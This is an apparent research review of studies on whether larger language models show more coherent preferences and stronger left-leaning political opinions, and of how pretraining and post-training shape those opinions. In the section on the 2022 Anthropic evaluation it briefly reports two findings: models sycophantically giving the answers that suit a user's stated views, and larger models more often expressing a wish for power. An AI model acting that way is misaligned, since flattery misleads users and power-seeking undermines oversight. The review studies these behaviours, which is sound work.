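P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means differ by 1. If both variances are 1, the probability is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If both are 0.25, it is Φ(1/√0.5), or 0.92. The firmer preference here comes entirely from less variation, with the average gap between the outcomes unchanged.

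Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models chose with more confidence, and that the fitted utilities reproduced their choices more accurately. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, also became rarer. A model that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and this share also rose with capability.

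However, rising confidence and falling cycles are partly the same finding. If three outcomes have means 1 apart and one choice is drawn for each pair, the formula gives a cycle about 10% of the time when the variances are 1. When the variances are 0.25, it gives a cycle about 0.8% of the time, although the ranking is identical. Fewer cycles may therefore show that a model follows its ranking with less noise, without showing that smaller models have no ranking.

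Option bias also complicates the comparison, because the method treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when they have to choose. GPT-4o tended to choose "A" on pairs where it had no firm preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". This explanation is plausible for large models, whose letter bias appears mainly when the two options are close, but less convincing for small models, in which a strong bias towards "A" can hide a real preference.

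The trend is also more directly about capability than size, because the charts order the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. All the listed models are chat models, so we can't tell from the results whether the rankings come from pretraining. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were checked for whether their rankings stayed similar when the wording, language and option labels changed, and the correlations were high for both.

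Choosing between hypothetical outcomes has no consequences for a model, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 newer models had to work on whatever they chose. They either answered one of two questions like those people post on Quora or started one of two professional tasks. More capable models had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the professional tasks. They also had fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. Without the models that had a strong bias towards the option listed first or second, that correlation weakened only to −0.60. On the professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which is indistinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues argue that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for judging behaviour,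 but a trend caused by position bias is weak evidence that larger models have more settled values.

### Making an outcome better by degrees

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a model's values are coherent just because a utility function fits its choices among a fixed list of outcomes, since it is easy to fit one to choices already made. They test whether the model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model picks A over B, it should normally also pick an improved A over B.

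Claude Opus 4.6 turned outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list into ladders, each with seven versions of one outcome ordered from worst to best and the original in the middle. Only one valued feature, such as the quality of a generator, changes along a ladder. Human reviewers marked 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then checked all 146 for order and unintended changes, which left 100. Models chose between each version and each of 30 other statements 20 times, with the order of the options balanced. For each ladder and comparison statement, a model passed if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one version to the next better one.

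The table shows pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through the question before answering.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
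| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best in both conditions, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger ones without it. Two small non-reasoning models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B Ministral model, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, but the evidence comes mostly from GPT-5.4, because reasoning made little difference to Opus and Nemotron and lowered GLM-4.5's score. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make small models more coherent. If so, comparing sizes within a modern family does not isolate the effect of more parameters.

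The pass rate is a flawed measure of coherence because a flat line never falls, so a model passes even if it rejects all seven versions of an outcome every time. A model that mostly ignores an improvement can therefore outscore one that responds to it unevenly. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its choices barely changed along the ladders, and a statistical test found a reliable upward trend in only 58% of its curves with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest score among the tuned models, but the test found a reliable upward trend in 86% of its curves.

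The only base model, GLM-4.5 Base, passed 10.1% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues scored it from log-probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so even a tiny dip could make it fail. Its score is still far above chance, since seven random numbers come out in ascending order only once in 5,040 tries. Religion and personal freedom had the lowest average pass rates, around 40%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about these topics in their training text, but there was only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom.

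The results are compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, partly because the two tests differ so much in difficulty. Three outcomes drawn from a varied list are often far apart in value, so a model can order them correctly despite some noise. To pass a ladder, a model must get six small steps in a row right. If it got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 61% of the time, close to the average of 59.5% across all the configurations tested. *Utility Engineering* also included models as small as 0.5B, whereas the smallest in *Incoherent Values?* had 3B, so a gain concentrated among very small models would appear only in the earlier study.

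A model can also fail on a ladder without having cyclic preferences. If it picks A over B 95% of the time and the improved A over B only 90% of the time, it has failed, but it still prefers both versions to B. The Thurstonian formula allows this even when the model ranks the options in the right order. Suppose B has a mean of 0 and A a mean of 1, each with a variance of 0.25, while the improved A has a mean of 1.2 but a variance of 2, perhaps because its unusual wording makes the model's choices erratic. The model then picks the improved A over the original 55% of the time, but it picks the original over B 92% of the time and the improved A over B only 79% of the time.

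## Which way larger models lean on political questionnaires

To see how political lean changes with model size, researchers usually give small and large models a political questionnaire and compare their scores. Nearly all the models compared are instruction-tuned, and the larger ones usually score further left. But most of these scores also move away from the centre when a model answers more firmly or less randomly, so the larger models' scores may partly reflect firmer or more consistent answers rather than views that are further left.

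### German voting advice

In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) gave five chat models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool, for that year's European election. The models could agree, disagree or stay neutral, and were tested in German and English. Llama 3 70B had the most pronounced political leaning. In German, its answers matched the Greens' by 88.2% and those of the far-right AfD by 21.1%, while the 7B models matched no party by more than 75%. In English, Llama 2 7B answered "Neutral" so often that the tool could not place it. Size alone does not explain this, because in English Llama 2 70B was nearly as neutral and Llama 3 8B never gave a neutral answer.

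Exler and colleagues used the 38 statements for Germany's 2025 federal election, which covered matters such as a general speed limit on motorways and a minimum wage of 15 euros. They tested the same five models and two 32B reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and s1. Their first formula measures how well a model's answers match a party's. With "Yes" coded as 0, "Neutral" as 1 and "No" as 2,

Alignment = (1/N) × Σ (1 − |Aₛ − Bₛ| / 2)

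where N is the number of statements, Aₛ is the party's answer to statement s and Bₛ is the model's. The same answer earns 1 point, opposite answers earn 0, and a neutral answer against a "Yes" or "No" earns 0.5. If a party answers yes, no and yes to three statements and a model answers yes, neutral and no, the alignment is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or 0.5.

The second formula turns the alignments into a position on a left–right scale:

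θ = (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + p₅n₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

Here p is a party's place in the seating order of the Bundestag, the German parliament: −1 for Die Linke (left), −0.5 for the SPD (centre-left), 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and 1 for the AfD. The n values are seats in an imaginary parliament, which the researchers shared out in proportion to the model's alignment with each party, so the alignments can be used as n in the formula. In English, Llama 3 70B aligned 78.95% with Die Linke, 69.74% with the SPD, 69.74% with the Greens, 38.16% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD. The top of the fraction is −78.95 − 34.87 + 0 + 19.08 + 25, or −69.74, and the bottom is 281.59, which gives −0.25, or 25% to the left.

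Averaged over both languages, the 7B and 8B models scored 9% to the left, the 32B models 14% and the 70B models 22%. For comparison, a model that agreed with Die Linke, the SPD and the Greens on everything, and with the other two parties on nothing, would score only 50%.

The table gives each model's leftward score, worked out from the alignments that Exler and colleagues published.

| | German | English |
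|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| s1 32B | 12.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 15.0% | 10.6% |

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from comparing models within each of the two Llama series. In both languages, the 70B model is 8 to 12 points further left than the small one. That gap is larger than the average difference between the languages (3.5 points) or between Llama 2 and Llama 3 (3 points).

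The 32B models add much less evidence, because they belong to neither series. DeepSeek R1 32B averages about 13%, the same as Llama 3 8B, and in English it is closer to the centre than either small Llama. Mistral also lowers the small models' average considerably. Without Mistral, they average 12%, only 2 points below the 32B models.

The seating order is also a questionable scale, since it counts agreement with the Greens as centrist and treats the gap between the Greens and the SPD as equal to the gap between the CDU/CSU and the AfD. But the models matched the SPD and the Greens about equally well, so swapping those two parties changes no score by more than 1.5 points, which would not affect the Llama comparisons.

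### Why noise looks like centrism

A model that answers "Neutral" to everything has an alignment of 0.5 with every party that always says yes or no. All five parties then get the same number of seats, and θ is (−1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0. A model that picks "Yes" or "No" by coin flip gets the same result on average. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a model with no political opinions from a convinced centrist.

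Noise in some of a model's answers moves its score part of the way to the centre. Suppose a model has alignments of 0.8 with Die Linke, 0.7 with the SPD and the Greens, 0.4 with the CDU/CSU and 0.3 with the AfD. Its score is 22% to the left. A second model has the same politics but expresses them on only a representative half of the statements, and answers the rest with "Neutral" or at random. Each of its alignments is halfway between the first model's and 0.5, and its score is 12% to the left. The gap between these two invented models is nearly as large as the gap between the real 70B models and the small ones, although the two invented models hold the same views.

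Mistral 7B scored 2.4% in English because it answered "Neutral" to all but three statements. The s1 model gave 21 neutral answers in German and none in English, and its score rose from 12.6% in German to 17.1% in English. Llama 3 8B also gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English, but it scored about 13% in both languages, so its remaining German answers must have leaned further left than its English ones.

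How often a model stays neutral also depends on the prompt. In the 2024 study by Rettenberger and colleagues, the models were more neutral in English, but in the 2025 study by Exler and colleagues, they gave about seven more neutral answers in German than in English. Both the statements and the instructions changed between the studies. Rettenberger and colleagues began the model's reply with words announcing a one-word opinion, while Exler and colleagues asked models to wrap their answers in tags.

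Neutral answers can't explain the gap between the two Llama 3 models in English, because neither model gave any, but random answers still could. Exler and colleagues used one wording per language and did not negate or reverse the statements, so nobody knows how many of the 8B model's answers would have stayed the same if the statements had been reworded.

### Seven models in fourteen languages

Rewording was central to the design of *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025). The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen 3 (8B, 14B and 32B) and Aya Expanse, a multilingual series from Cohere (8B and 32B), on the Political Compass Test. Each model answered the test's 62 propositions in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the request in each language.

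In all three families, the larger models were further towards the libertarian left. The difference was especially clear in Aya Expanse, where the 8B model's positions were scattered across several quadrants of the political compass, depending on the language, while nearly all of the 32B model's positions clustered on the libertarian left. This could be because the larger model has stronger left-wing views, or because both models have the same views and the smaller one expresses them less reliably.

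Gurgurov and colleagues compared each model's social scores across 14 languages and counted how many of the 91 language pairs differed significantly. The count rose from 28 to 53 between the small and large Aya models, and from 19 to 31 between the Llama models. For Qwen 3 it was 16 at 8B, 49 at 14B and 43 at 32B. They suggest that larger models form more finely differentiated political representations of each language. A simpler explanation is that a larger model's answers vary less between the 11 versions of the request, so a statistical test can detect smaller differences. This would also explain how the large Aya model could have both a tighter cluster and more significant differences.

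Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian did not follow the general pattern. In Turkish, Aya Expanse 8B was firmly on the authoritarian right. The 32B model was closer to the centre, a shift in the usual direction, but did not reach the left. Llama 3.1 70B's answers in Turkish and Slovenian remained among its most centrist. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) found a similar dependence on language with a version of the test adapted for Pakistan. GPT models were on the libertarian left in English and the authoritarian left in Pakistani languages. A trend with model size in English may therefore not hold when people use the same models in other languages.

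Two weaknesses make the comparison between sizes less certain. To check for bias toward particular answer options, which ran from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", the researchers only counted how often models chose each one. Models also differed in how often they failed to give a valid answer. Llama 3.1 8B failed much more often than the 70B version in Russian and Spanish, but in the Aya series the larger 32B model failed more often, most of all in Persian.

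### Four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3

*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, has the most careful design of these studies. It covers instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, and Qwen 3 models at 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. The researchers gave each model the Political Compass Test in 300 setups, varying the language, instructions, answer labels and other features. They reversed the options, the labels or both in three-quarters of the setups, so that a model that chose answers only by label or position would average a score at the centre.

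Averaging over many setups matters because the test is noisy. The researchers reconstructed its scoring rule and calculated that the economic score of a model answering at random has a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from −10 to 10. In a single run, such a model could easily land 2 points to the left or right by chance.

To distinguish centrism from noise, the researchers looked at individual propositions as well as the final position. They took each model's most probable answer to each proposition and calculated the share of answers that were one of the two "strongly" options and the share that leaned left on economic questions or libertarian on social ones. Random answers would make both shares about 0.50.

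Gemma 3 1B landed near the centre of the compass because its strong answers in opposite directions cancelled out. It chose a "strongly" option on 79% of the economic questions, and exactly half of its answers pointed left. The direction of its answers stayed the same whichever political camp it was told to answer as a member of. The 27B model gave milder answers when the researchers told it to be a centrist. Its share of "strongly" answers on economic questions fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left, compared with 71% before.

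The next table shows the share of answers that lean left or libertarian, first when the model is given no role and then when it is told to answer as a left-wing libertarian.

| | Economic, no role | Social, no role | Economic, in role | Social, in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
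| Gemma 3 27B | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

When the models are given no role, the share of left-wing answers rises with each increase in model size, in both families and on both scales. This is the strongest evidence that larger tuned models lean further left on the test. But even the 27B model gave right-wing answers to more than a quarter of the economic questions.

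The columns on the right suggest that much of the trend comes from a growing ability to answer consistently in any direction. Gemma 3 4B hardly moved further left on economic questions when told to, so its small default lean is weak evidence of how left-wing it would be if it could answer more reliably. On social questions, Gemma 3 27B was 0.20 above chance by default and 0.44 above chance in the role, so its default lean was 45% of the lean it showed on request. For the other models above 1B, this share ranged from 38% to 54%, with no common trend by size. On economic questions, it was lower in the largest model of each family than in the 4B model. These ratios are rough, especially for the 4B models, whose answers are so close to chance that rounding matters. They also depend on how well each model plays a role, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. Even so, the larger models' default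 answers did not become more left-wing relative to their answers in the role.

How a question is asked can shift a model's score as much as a change in model size might. The Qwen models scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian when they reasoned in writing before choosing than when the researchers read the probabilities of the answer labels directly. Only 12 prompts per model were comparable, so the exact figures are uncertain. Röttger and colleagues found that free-text answers moved GPT-3.5 and Mistral to the right on economic questions, so the direction of the shift varies between models.

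### Results that break the pattern

If larger models really are more libertarian, they should be less willing to let governments restrict people's rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (March 2026) tested this willingness with 144 scenarios in eight languages. In each, a government limits a right for some purpose, such as by detaining people without charge to prevent terrorism. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 (strongly reject the measure) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

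The researchers compared model sizes within Qwen 3 (8B to 235B), Gemma 3 (4B to 27B) and Mistral (12B to 123B). They found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement, even though larger models in two of these families gave more libertarian answers on the Political Compass. Language did make a clear difference, with GPT-3.5 averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. Many scenarios give the government a reason to limit rights, such as a hurricane or civil unrest, and a model can accept a curfew after a hurricane without agreeing that authority is generally good. The scenarios also don't fit a left–right scale well. The models were more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights than political and civil ones, and the rights they most readily limited included both property and education. The absence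 of a trend is therefore evidence against a general libertarian shift with size, but only weak evidence about economic policy. The smallest model in the comparison had 4B parameters, so the study also didn't cover the sizes at which Gemma 3 showed no political direction.

In the questionnaire studies, no model family moved consistently to the right as its models got larger. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) did find this pattern in one family, Gemma 3, whose larger models shifted to the right when summarising a balanced set of news articles.

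The choice of questions can also change which way a single model leans. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, with their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models looked left-wing on the questionnaire, but their referendum votes were closest to those of centrist parties. Grok and Mistral also tended strongly to vote no, supporting only 3 and 8 of the 48 proposals respectively. The researchers attribute this to an aversion to change rather than to ideology.

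The lean does not always disappear when models are tested on real votes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* found that models' votes on parliamentary motions matched those of left and centre-left parties better than those of right-wing ones. Motions and referendums are both concrete proposals, so the difference in results cannot simply be that models are left-wing on abstract questions and moderate on concrete ones. A party's votes may also reflect whether it is in government, whereas a Swiss referendum puts a single measure to the whole electorate.

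### How far the claim holds, and what a clean test needs

Among instruction-tuned models with published weights, larger models generally score further left on the Wahl-O-Mat and the Political Compass. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the largest model tested was further left overall than the smallest. The largest of these had 70B parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's leading commercial models, whose sizes are mostly secret. The results do not show that size itself causes the change, or that the larger models' underlying positions are more left-wing. A single score can also hide mixed positions, such as support for both generous welfare and strict policing.

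A cleaner test would compare models of many sizes from one family, all trained on the same text and given the same post-training. Matching the post-training matters because *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training changes a model's score even when the training data has no particular political content. It also found that the phrasing of the prompt affects the score, while settings such as temperature have little influence, so the test should include several wordings, along with negated and reversed statements.

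It should also use a model's adjusted responses, which average over all orders of the options, to judge which side the model takes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* balanced the orders across its 300 setups, but each setup used only one order. If a small model's top answer changes with the order, its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out in the average, even if its adjusted responses would slightly favour the left-wing answer.

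Finally, the test should report lean and strength separately. In an invented example, a small model gives the left-wing answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 on eight questions out of ten and 0.4 on the other two. A large model gives it 0.95 on the same eight and 0.05 on the other two. Lean is the probability of the left-wing answer minus that of the right-wing answer, averaged over the questions. It is 0.12 for the small model and 0.54 for the large one. Strength is the average size of that difference, ignoring its direction, and it is 0.2 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one. Dividing lean by strength gives 0.6 for both. The large model would look more than four times as left-wing on an ordinary questionnaire score, although the two models take the same side on every question.

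## What pretraining contributes and what later training adds

Nearly all the models that scored further left at larger sizes had gone through post-training. The larger models may lean further left because they absorb the political patterns in their pretraining text more fully, or because they respond more strongly to the same post-training. A chat model's answers reflect both phases, so researchers can only separate these explanations by testing base models as well.

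### Two explanations and their predictions

According to the pretraining explanation, larger models form stronger opinions while learning to predict text, so a large base model should give firmer answers than a small one before either is tuned. According to the uptake explanation, base models of every size express little opinion, and larger models respond more readily to post-training. The gap between a base model and its tuned version should then widen with size, and a larger model should need fewer post-training steps to reach a given strength of opinion.

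The table shows both patterns with invented numbers, where 0 is an even split between two answers and 1 is certainty.

| | 1B | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining explanation, base models | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining explanation, tuned models | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Uptake explanation, base models | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uptake explanation, tuned models | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Tuned models would have the same scores under either explanation, so a study of chat models alone can't show which is right. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the adjusted answers of base models were nearly even at all sizes, which fits the uptake explanation better.

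However, those answers do not rule out a contribution from pretraining. A base model may have learned which political views are common and which go together, yet have no tendency to state any particular one when given a questionnaire. Tuning could give the model a consistent persona whose views come from the pretraining text. The strength of the opinions would then follow the uptake pattern, while their direction would come from pretraining.

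Researchers can look for the source of the direction of a model's opinions by tuning different base models on the same data and comparing the results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. It swapped tuning data between base models, including OLMo and T5, and found that the results were more alike when models shared their pretraining than when they shared their tuning data. Cognitive biases are not political opinions, but the same design would work for both.

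### The 2022 Anthropic evaluation

The question became widely known through *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which Anthropic published in 2022 with the data company Surge AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research organisation. The details below come from published discussion of the paper, chiefly Scott Alexander's essay *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* (2023), not from the paper itself.

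The researchers had a language model write the questions, because writing hundreds of fair ones about many ideologies takes a lot of work. The model produced statements that people with a given outlook would accept or reject, and estimated how likely such a person was to agree with each. For example, it estimated about a 96% chance that a liberal would agree with "Climate change is real and a significant problem". Human reviewers checked a sample and overwhelmingly agreed with the labels. Other sets of statements covered conservatism, several religions, atheism and schools of ethics.

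The researchers then presented the statements to models of seven sizes: 810M, 1.6B, 3.5B, 6.4B, 13B, 22B and 52B parameters. They also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training based on human ratings. The raters rewarded only helpfulness, and the models did not receive the training against harmful replies that usually accompanies it.

Alexander reads the results as showing that larger models mostly learn faster from the training, and that size has no strong effect of its own. He infers this uptake explanation from a single chart, which is the best-known evidence for it. But he writes that the paper does not present the results by size where it should, so his reading depends on his guess that a figure apparently about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is mislabelled and contains them.

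He also found that as models grew larger and received more training, they endorsed more liberal statements and more conservative ones, and more Christian statements and more atheist ones. The only exceptions were a few of the most offensive opinions. Training raised agreement with liberal statements more than with conservative ones, so the net shift was to the left. Models also showed a net shift towards Eastern religions over Abrahamic ones, and perhaps towards religion over atheism.

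Alexander thinks the models went from having no opinions to having a mixture of strong ones. This is plausible for politics, since a person can be liberal on abortion and conservative on crime, but harder to accept for religion, because no coherent speaker becomes both more Christian and more atheist. A growing tendency to say yes would also produce the pattern, and some tuning data encourage agreement. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances through post-training, found that models tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, were more inclined to support whatever position they were asked about. A general tendency to agree should raise both sides by similar amounts and largely cancel out in the net shifts, which makes them more informative than the separate increases.

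Alexander suggests that the net shifts arose because raters rewarded niceness and the models learned to answer as a stereotypically nice, helpful person would. If the training text portrays Buddhists as especially kind, a model trained to be kind may sound Buddhist. He offers this only as a theory, and later evidence does not clearly support it. When *The Assistant Axis* steered base models towards the assistant character, the models mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often.

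An expert Alexander consulted suggested instead that the models were sycophantic, giving whatever opinion they predicted the questioner held. In a separate test in the same paper, users gave short biographies of themselves before asking a political question. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, models increasingly gave the answer that suited the user, and RLHF made little difference. These results fit the pretraining explanation for sycophancy. But when *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gave newer models cues that favoured a particular answer, four of the five base models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often as their tuned versions did. The two studies used different prompts and cues, so it is unclear how sycophantic base models are.

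### Opinions of a character

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, objected that the answers in the 2022 evaluation belong to a character. The prompts cast the model as an assistant talking with a human, so its answers show what it predicts this assistant would say. The same model could portray people who would say the opposite. Nostalgebraist was responding to the paper's finding that larger models more often express a wish for power, but the objection applies equally to politics and religion.

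If the objection is right, a trend with model size may only show that larger models represent the assistant more definitely. This affects base models most. An untuned model prompted with the opening of a conversation between a human and a helpful assistant is already predicting what that assistant would say, so its answers are not a neutral baseline for measuring what tuning adds.

Alexander replies that a portrayed character can still have real effects. An android that faithfully simulated Napoleon might try to conquer the world, even if it could also simulate other people. Anthropic has since set out its own version of the character view in *The Persona Selection Model*, which treats the assistant's traits as a key factor in how AI assistants behave. Alexander's reply works well for chat products, where nearly everyone meets the assistant character. But it doesn't support the broader claim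 that larger models themselves hold stronger opinions, because a model could become more liberal as an assistant and no more liberal in its other roles. A good comparison of base and tuned models would therefore put the same questions in several settings, such as a forum thread or an interview, as well as a conversation with an assistant.

### Political slant in the training text

If an assistant's opinions come from its training text, the text should lean the same way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* checked this for OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose developers published their data and whose pretraining text does not overlap. The researchers sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

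Only OLMo 3 has published data for every stage examined. Its pretraining has a main phase and a shorter one on more carefully filtered text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to give a higher probability to the better of two replies.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
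| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, by 1.66 to 6.28 times. The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is more one-sided. Labelling errors probably do not create this imbalance. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have missed a larger share of the left-leaning text in the datasets.

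In a second check, based on which news outlets the documents came from, left-leaning outlets supplied 80–86% of the matched documents in three pretraining datasets. This is limited evidence that the datasets favor left-leaning outlets, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79%, count as left-leaning. A dataset that drew equally on every outlet would give nearly the same result.

The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on the eight policy issues from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They scored the data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the sum of the two. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. They scored the models by collecting 2,160 answers to each of the earlier study's 239 statements, across different wordings and instructions, and averaging them on a scale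 from −1 to 1.

Across the eight issues, the data scores and model scores had an average correlation of 0.88. In OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91–0.92 for the base model and reached 0.96 after fine-tuning. The base models' stances were weak but mostly in the same direction as the tuned models' stances. OLMo 3 and Falcon2 each had no significant stance on two issues. Pythia was the exception, with no significant stance on four issues, a slight preference for restricting migration, and a correlation of only 0.66, which is not statistically significant. It also gave many invalid answers.

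These results suggest that the direction of a model's stances is largely present after pretraining and that post-training makes the stances stronger. The correlation supports only the first claim, because halving all of a model's stances would leave it unchanged. The evidence for the second is that stances grow stronger across the successive OLMo 3 versions. Part of this increase may come from the base model's difficulty in following the instructions, since erratic answers pull an average towards zero. The stance in the fine-tuning data is also significantly stronger than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, so the tuned model could be learning new slant as well as expressing what it already had.

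With only eight issues, the correlations are imprecise. Falcon2's is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues also fall into two groups, because stances in both the models and the data are mostly for the left-wing policies and against the right-wing ones. That shared split can produce a high correlation even if the smaller differences between issues don't match.

The study also cannot show that a model's opinions come from its own dataset in particular, because the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. The OLMo 3 base model correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 correlates at 0.95 with The Pile, so the base model's correlation with The Pile must be at least about 0.75, even though it was not trained on The Pile. OLMo 3 is also the only family with data for both phases. The study does not compare models of different sizes, so it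 provides evidence about where the direction comes from but not about why larger models might express it more strongly.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions, about 32 US Supreme Court cases. The answers of two tuned versions of an earlier OLMo 7B model correlated with the slant of their pretraining text at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with the post-training data. This also suggests that pretraining helps set the direction of a model's opinions, though the correlations are weaker than those on eight broad issues, and the study did not test the base model.

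### How tuning can enlarge a small imbalance

A controlled experiment shows that post-training can also create a lean. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions whose most common answer differs between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models of 7B or 8B parameters on sets of answers in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then measured how often each model gave one group's answer, as a share of the times it gave either group's.

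A model that faithfully reproduced a 70% Democratic tuning set would score 0.7. Liu and colleagues found that tuned models exaggerated the lean of their data when answering reworded questions from the tuning set, whichever training method they used. Recording only a model's most probable answer should produce some exaggeration, because a probability of 0.7 then counts the same as certainty. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

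The lean also spread, though less strongly, to questions the tuning set did not cover. Further supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set could bring Llama 3.1 8B back to about 0.5, but DPO on a balanced set changed its lean little.

The one-sided political text in a dataset such as Dolci SFT could therefore make a model lean further than the text itself does. But ordinary tuning data contain few direct answers to survey questions, so the effect may be much weaker in real chat models. The main experiment also covered only a narrow range of model sizes, so it did not test whether larger models exaggerate the imbalance more. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that tuning can change scores even without such an imbalance.

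### Base models that cannot answer the question

Some early evidence seemed to show that pretraining adds no political lean. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Most tests placed the chat models left of centre. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from random answers.

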